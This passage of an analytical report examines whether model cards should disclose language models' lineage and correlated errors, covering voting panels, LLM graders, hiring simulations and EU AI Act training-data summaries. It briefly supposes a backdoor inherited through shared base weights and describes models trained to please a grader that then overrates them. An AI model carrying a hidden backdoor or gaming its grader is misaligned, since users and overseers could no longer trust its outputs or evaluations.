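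The overlap between pairs of models also doesn't determine how often three will fail together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, with A missing 1 and 2, and B missing 1 and 3. If C misses 1 and 4, every pair shares one error, and all three fail on question 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares one error, but the three never fail together. Chen found that all 67 models failed together on 17 of the 330 mathematics questions, about two and a half times as many as a standard estimate based on their pairwise correlations predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on so few questions.

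Finally, a measurement applies only to the versions of the two models that were tested. None of the three models in Spiro's study is current, and a new version may fix some old errors and introduce others. The figure on one model's card can therefore become outdated when only the other model changes. A useful entry would have to give the date, the exact versions, the questions and the settings.

### How much lineage explains

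Recent measurements show that models from the same company fail together only slightly more often, or no more often, than models from different companies. If lineage were the main cause of shared errors, the difference should be much larger.

| Test | Average error correlation, same company or family | Average error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Four easier tests (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
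| MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers on RewardBench (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise could not distinguish models of the same family from other pairs.

These comparisons probably understate the effect of lineage, because company names are an unreliable guide to which models are related. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 come from different companies but started from the same weights, while GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of any earlier OpenAI model. Undisclosed distillation between companies would make company names even less reliable. Full lineage entries would let researchers sort the pairs correctly and measure how much of the remaining correlation has another cause.

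For now, a known common ancestor is a good reason to expect two models to share errors, especially when one is a light modification of the other. The lack of a common ancestor is a much weaker reason to expect their errors to differ. A hospital that chose a GPT model and a Claude model because their cards listed no common ancestor would still have to test both on its own cases to learn how often they get the same case wrong.

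## What the information is worth to people who combine models

People combine models in four main ways. They take a majority vote among models, for example on whether a comment breaks a website's rules. They have one model check or grade another's work. They keep a backup model for requests that the first one can't handle. And sometimes they combine models without planning to, as when many employers screen job applicants with similar models. Shared errors can undermine all four. But information about shared errors is useful only if it changes someone's choice and she couldn't easily have found it herself.

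### What shared errors cost

Suppose one model checks another. Each is wrong on a share *p* of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both are then wrong on a share

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If one model checks another's answers and each alone is wrong on 10% of cases, how many mistakes the checker misses depends on how correlated their errors are. Assuming the checker misses exactly the mistakes it would have made itself, independent errors mean that both are wrong on 1% of cases, and the checker misses one in ten of the first model's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.44, close to the 0.42 that Chen measured among six models of similar accuracy, both are wrong on 5%, and the checker misses half. A real checker may do better, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A backup model would likewise handle nine in ten of the first model's failures if their errors were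 independent, but only half at a correlation of 0.44.

A majority vote of three models on a yes-or-no question is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ of questions, or 2.8% when *p* is 10%. The simplest way to add correlation is to assume a common cause that makes all three models right or wrong together on a share ρ of questions, while they err independently on the rest. The vote is then wrong on a share

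ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)[3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³]

At a correlation of 0.44, the vote's error rate is 0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 2.8%, or 6.0%. The vote removes 40% of a single model's errors, compared with 72% if the models' errors were independent.

The same correlation can lead to a different result when it has a different cause. In the earlier example with 200 hard questions, each of which a model had a 50% chance of missing, the correlation was also 0.44. But a majority of three such models would also be wrong on half of those questions, making 100 errors, as many as one model alone. If three models are each wrong on 100 questions and every pair shares 50 errors, the vote can be wrong on as few as 50 questions (if all three share the same 50 errors) or as many as 150 (if no error is common to all three).

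Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If four of ten models give the right answer to a sum and the other six give six different wrong ones, the right answer wins with 40% of the votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can then succeed despite substantial correlation between models. For open-ended questions, whether models give the same wrong answer therefore matters more than whether they fail on the same questions.

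### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes is the number of independent models whose average would vary as little as that of the actual panel. To derive it, count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One vote has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *N* independent votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. If the votes are correlated, each vote also varies together with the *N* − 1 others, which raises the variance of the average to

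[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this expression to show why adding models stops helping. Setting it equal to the variance for *n* independent votes gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of ρ = 0.44, three models count as 1.6 independent votes and ten count as 2.0. Adding more models never raises the total above 1/ρ, or 2.3.

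The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, so it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The group of three models with a common cause and the group of three that make mistakes on hard questions are each worth 1.6 votes, but one group's majority is wrong on 6% of questions and the other's on 10%.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit on accuracy itself. They assume that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every model, and that each model adds random noise of its own. An unlimited number of models averages out the noise but not the difficulty, which leaves an error rate of

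Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*r*)

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *r* is the tetrachoric correlation, which is usually higher than the ordinary correlation. Across 12 models answering medical questions, *r* averaged 0.55. At that correlation, a panel of unlimited size whose models are each wrong 10% of the time would still be wrong on 4.2% of questions.

### Votes compared with the best single model

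*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five models already gave the equivalent of 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

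The vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. That estimate accounts for question difficulty, but Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. The questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the shortfall than the 7% Kohli estimates.

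Even unanimous votes were less reliable than they looked. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. Nine models that erred independently would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from two different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the 2.09 expected from seven models with the original average correlation. Giving more accurate models more weight raised accuracy only slightly, to 72.2%.

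On other tasks, the vote did worse than the best model. The table also includes the 15-model vote from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second source (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
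| Judging which answer is better (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The Colombian law paper blames correlated errors. It reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure doesn't show that the panel could answer nearly every question. The models also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% accuracy, but each had one vote. The weaker models could outvote the best one because they outnumbered it and tended to choose the same wrong option.

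Whether a vote is worthwhile depends on what the user would do without it. The average model in Kohli's main test was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random. On Colombian law, it was almost ten points better. Voting can help a user who doesn't know which model is best for her task, but a user who does know is often better off using that model alone.

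Such comparisons choose the best model in hindsight, which is unfair to the vote. To measure how much this matters, Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The vote beat the trio's best member in 10.0% of cases. When he picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of cases. Hindsight therefore explains some of the vote's poor record, but the chosen member still usually did at least as well.

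### When mixed panels help

Mixed panels can do well when their members have similar accuracy or make different kinds of mistakes. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports one of the clearest gains, on yes-or-no legal questions. The best single model and prompt scored 84.9%. A vote among three differently prompted copies of one Llama model scored 87.2%, and a vote among nine combinations of model and prompt, drawn from several families, scored 91.9%. Llama tended to err toward "yes" and the other models toward "no", so their errors could offset each other in a vote. Pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, and pairs from the same family on 11.4%.

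Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. The three-model group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. Its errors were less alike, so by Kish's formula its three answers count as 1.63 independent votes, compared with 1.15 for the best model's three answers. The advantage disappeared when the models' accuracy differed too much, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one.

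Fortuna and Bertalanič found smaller gains on numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with single-model teams, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. Debate didn't help much either. Three rounds cut the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the error its members shared almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers might have trusted their near-unanimity too much.

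### When one model grades another

Many developers and researchers use a language model to grade other models' answers, since human grading is slow and expensive. A grader that shares a model's mistakes will tend to mark them as correct.

Suppose a grader answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and someone uses its answers as the answer key. Two candidate models each get 700 right. The first shares 150 of the grader's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 120 of them. It matches the key on those 120 and on the 650 questions that it and the grader both get right, so it scores 77%. The second shares only 80 of the grader's errors and gives the same wrong answer on 30. It matches the key on those 30 and on the 580 questions that it and the grader both get right, so it scores 61%. The scores differ by 16 points even though the candidates are equally accurate. A perfect model would score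 only 80%, because the key is wrong on 200 questions.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the HELM leaderboard by using the most accurate model from each company as the answer key. Each of these models overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured each grader's similarity to the model it graded by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After accounting for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model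 had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The researchers could not vary similarity alone, so they have not proved that it causes the higher scores, though the answer-key example shows how it could.

If model cards disclosed behavioral overlap, a company choosing between two models could avoid a grader that is much more similar to one of them, or have people check a sample of its grades. Disclosing lineage would also help if a developer had used the same grader to train one of the models. Reinforcement learning would have pushed that model toward answers the grader scores highly, so the grader's later scores for it would probably be too high. A buyer is unlikely to suspect this unless the card names the models that gave feedback in training.

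### When many employers use similar models

When employers screen applicants with similar models, an applicant whom one model underrates may be turned down everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with their 20 models' ratings of 60 résumés. In the first simulation, every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest for the same job description. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. With 20 different models, about 20% still got none. Some of these exclusions may have been correct, because the applicant was unsuitable for the job.

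The second simulation was closer to a real job market. Each firm had one position, and applicants with several offers took the one they liked best. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. Firms did best when they used recent models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their higher accuracy more than made up for it.

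Some applicants even benefited when all firms used the same model. An applicant who impressed one firm impressed all of them and could choose among their offers, so those who found work got jobs they liked better. The number of applications also mattered less. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

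A model card is of limited use here. It doesn't show which models other employers use, and an employer has little reason to pick a less accurate model for the sake of applicants it will never meet. The rejected applicants don't choose the model. A regulator could do more with error correlations, but it would also need to know which firms use which models, and developers often don't know that.

### Would the figures change a choice?

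Suppose a user can run at most five models on each question. If she knew only their accuracy scores, she would pick the five most accurate, but if she also knew how the models' errors correlate, she could skip a model that repeats the others' mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues compared these two strategies on 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false medical questions.

The method starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the truth beyond what the answers of the models already chosen provide. In one run it picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it had picked by accuracy alone, the first four models would all have been from OpenAI.

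With five models, the method's average error on the medical questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for choosing by accuracy, or seven fewer mistakes per 1,000 questions. On a general knowledge test with four models, the error fell from 15.0% to 14.4%. These gains are small, and using five models instead of one also helped only slightly, since GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions in the five-model run.

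Choosing dissimilar models without regard to accuracy gave worse results. One version of the method penalized models for giving the same answers as those already chosen. Its second pick was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 66% accuracy, and the error of the combined models leveled off at around 17.3%. A user who chose models by the error correlations on their cards and ignored accuracy could make the same mistake.

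Turkmen and colleagues also had far more data than a card could hold. They used 80% of the questions, or about 6,700 labeled examples, to estimate how the models' answers combined. Pairwise correlations would support only a rougher version of the method, so the gain from a card would probably be even smaller.

Donghwan Kim's trios provide another test of whether such figures are useful. He measured how often the members of each trio failed together. Their accuracy scores alone accounted for 86% of the variation in this rate between trios, so existing cards already contain much of the information it provides. After he accounted for accuracy, trios that shared fewer failures gained more from voting. But the shared-failure rate was a poor guide to whether a trio's vote would beat its best member. Given one trio where the vote won and one where it didn't, ranking them by this rate would put them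 in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For most choices among well-known models, then, knowing the error correlation would make little difference. It is much more useful when two models are nearly the same. For example, a company that paid for Writer's palmyra-x-v3 to check Google's text-unicorn@001 would have caught hardly any mistakes, because the two almost always gave the same wrong answers.

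Lineage can also matter to someone choosing a backup model, even if the backup and the main model make different mistakes. If someone found a backdoor in the weights that Composer 2.5 inherited from Kimi K2.5, a company that used one as the backup for the other might have to stop using both on the same day. Testing how often the two models fail together on ordinary questions would not have revealed this risk.

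### Could users measure it themselves?

The main objection to putting error correlations on model cards is that users can measure them themselves on the task they care about. Correlations differ between tasks, so a figure from a mathematics test may be a poor guide to the correlation on clinical notes.

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, did this without help from any model card. They wanted to identify which of about 65,000 software packages for the Fedora Linux operating system use cryptography, as a step toward replacing methods that quantum computers could break. For privacy, they ran five small models on their own machines and took a majority vote. They also labeled 390 packages by hand.

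At first, the vote was right on 73% of the labeled packages, compared with 76% for the best single model, a Llama. After the researchers improved the prompts, the vote reached 85%, the same as the new best single model, DeepSeek R1. The vote was still the better first filter because it found 95% of the cryptographic packages in the sample, while DeepSeek found 81%. But the researchers improved the prompts using the same 390 packages, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic. Better prompts helped much more than any information about correlation on a model card could have.

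They estimated that the five models were worth about 1.6 votes, and concluded that adding more would never bring the total much above two. They then tried every group of three and chose DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral, giving more weight to finding cryptographic packages than to avoiding false alarms.

However, the 1.6 is not comparable with Kohli's 2.18. Hirsch and colleagues calculated it from how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages, without checking which votes were right. Five perfect models would always vote the same way, so this method would count them as one vote. A user who measures overlap herself can easily make this mistake, and so could a developer filling in a card.

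The work of measuring overlap is a weaker reply to the objection than it may seem. Ten models form 45 pairs, but each model has to answer the questions only once, and a short program can then compare every pair. Labeling the cases takes the most time. If a doctor needs five minutes for each, 1,000 cases take about 83 hours. But a hospital needs those labels anyway to find out how accurate each model is on its own patients. Once it has them, measuring overlap takes almost no extra work.

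The number of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. Among 100 cases, they would share about one error if their errors were independent and about five if the correlation were 0.44. Even a small test can therefore often reveal a strong connection, but it can't distinguish a correlation of 0.44 from one of 0.3, which would produce about four shared errors. Among 1,000 cases, the counts would be about 50 and 37, with random variation of about seven either way. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items, but the models in that study were wrong about a third of the time. More accurate models require more test cases, and a large public test can supply them more cheaply than a hospital can.

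Some users have no answer key. A company might have one model check another's legal research because nobody has time to read it, or a developer might use one model to supervise another whose work people can no longer judge well. These users depend most on the models failing separately, but they can't measure on their own cases whether the models do. When the models contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but their agreement could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake. The best evidence these users have may be a correlation measured on other questions and a list of common ancestors, though both are imperfect.

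Disclosure would also help before a purchase. A hospital can't run a thousand patient records through twenty companies' models before it has signed contracts that protect the data, so it has to draw up a shortlist first. If three of the five models on the list are fine-tunes of the same base, the hospital can keep the most accurate of the three and spend its testing time on models that are more likely to differ.

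## What laws and industry practice already require

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers who offer a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of what they trained it on, including the names of some of its ancestors. Many of these summaries are vague, and some appeared months late. Outside the EU, disclosure of lineage is mostly voluntary. Neither the EU's rules nor the common documentation formats require developers to report behavioral overlap.

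### The EU's public summary

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. Models with published weights are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in, and two of the form's entries cover lineage.

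Under "Model dependencies", a developer that made its model by modifying another general-purpose model names that model and links to its summary. Under "Synthetic data", the developer names the general-purpose models on the market whose outputs it trained on. The Commission's examples of such training are distillation and AI feedback during reinforcement learning. A description is enough for models not on the market, such as a developer's internal ones.

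Together, these entries come close to requiring developers to name every model they deliberately used in training. They cover data that a vendor generated for the developer, but not chatbot text that a web crawler happened to pick up. They also leave out models that only clean or label data, so a developer that filters its data with dozens of small models doesn't have to list them.

The template still allows some deliberate training on model outputs to go undisclosed. Users' conversations with a chatbot include a model's outputs, but the template treats them as user data and requires a developer that trains on them to describe only the product they came from. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists ChatGPT and Codex under user data without naming the models that generated the replies. The records of AI agents at work that Cursor used for Grok 4.5 would probably also count as user data, even if rivals'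 models generated much of the text.

The entry for base models covers only models already on the EU market. Developers also don't have to specify whether they trained on a teacher model's text or its output probabilities, a choice that affects how easily hidden traits pass to the new model.

A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish a summary of training data only if its changes are large enough to make it the developer of a new model. A light fine-tune may not meet that threshold, although the resulting model is especially likely to share its base model's mistakes. When a summary is required, the company describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original model for the rest.

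The Commission requires summaries so that copyright holders can enforce their rights and people can find out whether a developer used their personal data. It also wants the summaries to help researchers study models' limitations, and to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, so that they can guard against discrimination. It discusses distillation under competition, arguing that companies should be able to find out how others have used their models. These reasons have little to do with people who combine models.

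### How much detail the template requires

The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets, so the summaries reveal little about training-data overlap. A developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used thousands of times as much text as the other. Developers don't have to give the proportions of their sources, and they must name a private dataset from a data vendor only if its use is already public knowledge.

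Developers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the combined size of all the public datasets of its kind that they used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. A public collection of 50,000 medical answers would be far too small to require naming, even if most of the model's information about drug doses came from it. The rule works better for companies that modify an existing model, because they count only the data they added. A company that fine-tuned a model on 1 billion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset of more than 30 million tokens.

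The list of websites could be the most useful entry for comparing two models' data. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each, so a reader with two such lists could at least see whether the crawls drew on the same sites. But OpenAI gives only categories for GPT-6 Astra, such as "legal and government resources".

The European Commission's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it doesn't check individual works against the training data. An ancestor model that the developer left out could therefore be hard to catch.

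California's AB 2013, a training-data law that xAI has challenged in court, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

### The form that the public doesn't see

The AI Act also requires developers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build the models into their own products. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form for this. Each item on the form is marked for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities. Downstream companies receive their items without having to ask, while the authorities must request theirs. Developers do not have to publish the form.

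According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Code is voluntary, but the template for the summary is mandatory. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, points out that xAI used the template for Grok 4.5 even though the company stated that it had not signed the Code.

Chae and colleagues explain that the duty to inform downstream companies covers those that intend to use a model as well as those that already do. A company could therefore try to obtain the documentation before choosing a model. But the duty generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source license unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Someone who builds on a smaller open model has to rely on the public summary and whatever the developer chooses to put on the card.

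### From five summaries to eighty

Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search for summaries that started with six large developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. By January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, the researchers had found five summaries, none from those six companies. One of the five was a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, but Microsoft had not identified it as a summary under the AI Act.

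They checked each summary against 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had filled in an entry and whether a reader could understand it. A summary could earn full, half or no credit on each criterion, and the important criteria counted for more. Phi-4's summary scored only 9% for transparency in the part on synthetic and other data, although synthetic data was central to Microsoft's training of the Phi-4 models. In its SmolLM3 summary, Hugging Face left out the entry for models on the market that generated synthetic training data and put the information in the next entry. It also gave no details of the earlier model it modified to make SmolLM3. The Polish project SpeakLeash did describe its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model.

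The AI Office's power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026, as scheduled. Several training-content summaries appeared just before that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and Google's summary for the Gemma 4 models is dated July 31. Developers are supposed to publish a summary no later than the day a model goes on the EU market, but Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the market in November 2025 and dated the first version of its summary July 2, 2026. The deadline is later, in August 2027, only for models on the market before August 2, 2025.

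Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps a running count of public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts 39 as of August 7, only one of them from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's more recent page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80, now including summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

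The same page lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. Two are recent models from Writer, whose older palmyra-x-v3 gave almost exactly the same wrong answers as a Google model. The count is preliminary and depends on how one treats summaries that cover several models. It includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. None of the 80 summaries is from Moonshot or Alibaba, although other developers often base their own models on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. A company that fine-tunes one of these models and names it in its summary may therefore have no summary to link to.

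So far, the lab has graded 64 of the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI have received nothing better than a C+ on either scale. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. Some developers can earn good grades more easily because the template requires little about certain kinds of data. Bria, for instance, trains its image models only on licensed data, which it barely has to describe. The grades also reflect little about lineage, since synthetic data shares one of the eight equally weighted parts with miscellaneous sources.

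### What three developers disclosed about ancestors

Lineage entries vary even among the largest developers. The table compares OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
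|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | None for Gemini 3 Pro, which is the base of the others | "Not applicable" |
| Marketed models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among others | "Gemini 3 family" | Speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, without names |
| Other models that generated synthetic data | Specialized internal and third-party models, without names | Possibly fine-tuned internal models and models that are not general-purpose, without names | Unreleased Anthropic models, without names |

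OpenAI gives the most specific answer, but it doesn't say which version of GPT-5.6 it used. There are at least three (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the AI Accountability Lab found a summary only for Luna. The template requires developers to name only general-purpose models on the market, so OpenAI may not have to name the "specialized" third-party models. But a company that wants to use another developer's model to check Astra's work can't tell whether that model helped train Astra.

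Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is circular because it lists the Gemini 3 family as the source of synthetic data. This could mean that the later models learned from Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro came first, and readers can't tell from the summary whether an older Gemini model contributed to its training.

Google is clearer about base models. Like the EU template, the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* has a line called "Model dependencies", which lists Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can trace some models back more than one step by combining such cards with the summary. For example, the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model, and the summary lists Gemini 3 Pro as the base of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

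Anthropic gives only types of model where the template calls for names. "Large language models" could mean earlier Claude models, competitors' models or both. In *Claude Opus 5*, its notes on the summary, the AI Accountability Lab points out that the names are missing. If the AI Office accepted such an answer, readers would learn that the model has ancestors but not which ones.

### The base-model field and bills of materials

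Hugging Face lets developers disclose a base model but doesn't require it. If the developer of a fine-tune fills in the base-model field, Hugging Face displays the base on the model's page and lets users search for other models derived from it. A similar optional field lists the datasets the developer used and links to those on the platform. Programs can use these fields much more easily than a paragraph in an EU summary.

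Software companies keep a similar record called a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of all the components in a program, including those that other people wrote. When someone finds a security flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials extends this to models, the data used to build them and the links between them. A record like this would make it possible to recall a faulty model. Of the two main formats, SPDX includes a profile for AI in version 3.0, and CycloneDX has fields for machine learning models.

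A format doesn't help much if developers don't supply the information. The tools that generate AI bills of materials usually take their data from the model card, so they reproduce its gaps. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a study that traced 99.18% of the missing data fields in such bills to information that the card either lacked or contained in a section the tool did not read. It also describes a tool that found the technical paper for OLMo 2 but still reported the model's training energy as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Such a tool could also miss a teacher model that the developer named only in a paper.

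AI bills of materials are not yet widely used, according to Ajibode and colleagues. In their survey, only about one in seven of the people who publish or build on models used any tool for tracing lineage, and they complained that the tools could not handle inconsistent names and scattered information. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest linking bills of materials to model cards and giving every card the same minimum set of fields.

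### What studies of model cards have found

Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and conclude that developers rarely disclose distillation, synthetic data or AI feedback in a standard way. But they counted safety-related keywords, usage policies and licenses, so their figures don't show how many cards name a teacher model. How much a card contained depended mostly on the developer, and popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. If users were pushing developers to disclose more, the most popular models would probably have the fullest cards.

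Undocumented base models are a common problem for people who try to trace lineage. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 45.3% of people who build software with models and 40% of those who publish models named them as an obstacle. Among publishers, 54% said the information was scattered across different sites. The rules that builders thought would help most included a mandatory card template and a duty to disclose the models that a model depends on. But only 6.3% of builders counted hidden upstream models among their three biggest worries about using a model.

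More publishers attributed their incomplete cards to lack of time than to secrecy. Of those who answered the question, 64.1% said lack of time was always or often a reason, while only 10.3% said the same of proprietary details about the base model. Many of these publishers release only a few models a year on Hugging Face, and companies that sell access to closed models may well have different reasons.

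Some information missing from model cards is public elsewhere. Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that can write code and scored their documentation on 20 topics, including consent, pay and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references to papers and other documents. Lineage was not one of the topics, but it can also be disclosed outside the card. Cursor, for example, named Kimi K2.5 in its technical report on Composer 2 after leaving it out of the launch announcement.

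Links can also lead readers to the wrong information. Xu and colleagues found that some model documentation referred readers to documents about a different version of the model. In lineage disclosures, this mistake could cause readers to identify the wrong parent model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores large developers on 100 questions about how open they are. The latest edition, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six.

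Mistral, one of those six, received no points for disclosing how it acquired its data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral has since published EU summaries for several models, including Mistral Large 3. The summaries received mediocre grades, but the change suggests that a legal duty can make a company disclose some information it would not volunteer.

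Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* contains a real example of ancestry through web text. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages it had crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that its base model might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. If DeepSeek did not seek out these answers, neither a rule based on deliberate use nor the EU template would require it to name OpenAI's models. A note like DeepSeek's in the training data description would still help anyone planning to use a DeepSeek model to check an OpenAI model.

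### Behavioral overlap

None of these laws, forms or formats requires a developer to report how often its model makes the same mistakes as another. The EU template covers only what went into a model. Hugging Face's metadata fields for test results hold total scores, which are not enough to compare two models' mistakes.

On Hugging Face, developers can link a score to its source, which helps users measure overlap between models if the source also publishes each model's answer to each question. But the link is optional, and developers of closed models don't have to use Hugging Face. If no leaderboard has published the answers of the models a user wants to combine, she has to test them herself.

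## The case for withholding: trade secrets, contracts, security and cost

Developers can have good reasons for leaving lineage and training data off a model card. The information may be a trade secret. Publishing it may expose the developer to a lawsuit, help attackers, or cost more than it is worth to readers. These objections have some force against disclosing lineage, more against disclosing training data, and much less against disclosing error correlation between two models, which anyone with access to both can measure without the developers' help.

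### What trade secret law protects

Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law protects the owner against theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but not against people who work out the secret honestly. For example, a baker can sue a former employee who sells a secret cake recipe, but not a rival who buys the cake and works out the recipe by tasting it.

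Any customer of two models can calculate how their errors correlate on a public test, so that correlation is hard to call a trade secret. A base model's name can also be hard to keep secret. The name of Composer 2's base model stayed hidden for only a few hours, until Fynn found the identifier in the editor's traffic. Training data is easier to keep secret, because outsiders can guess some of the sources from a model's answers but can't reconstruct the whole list.

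### California's training-data law

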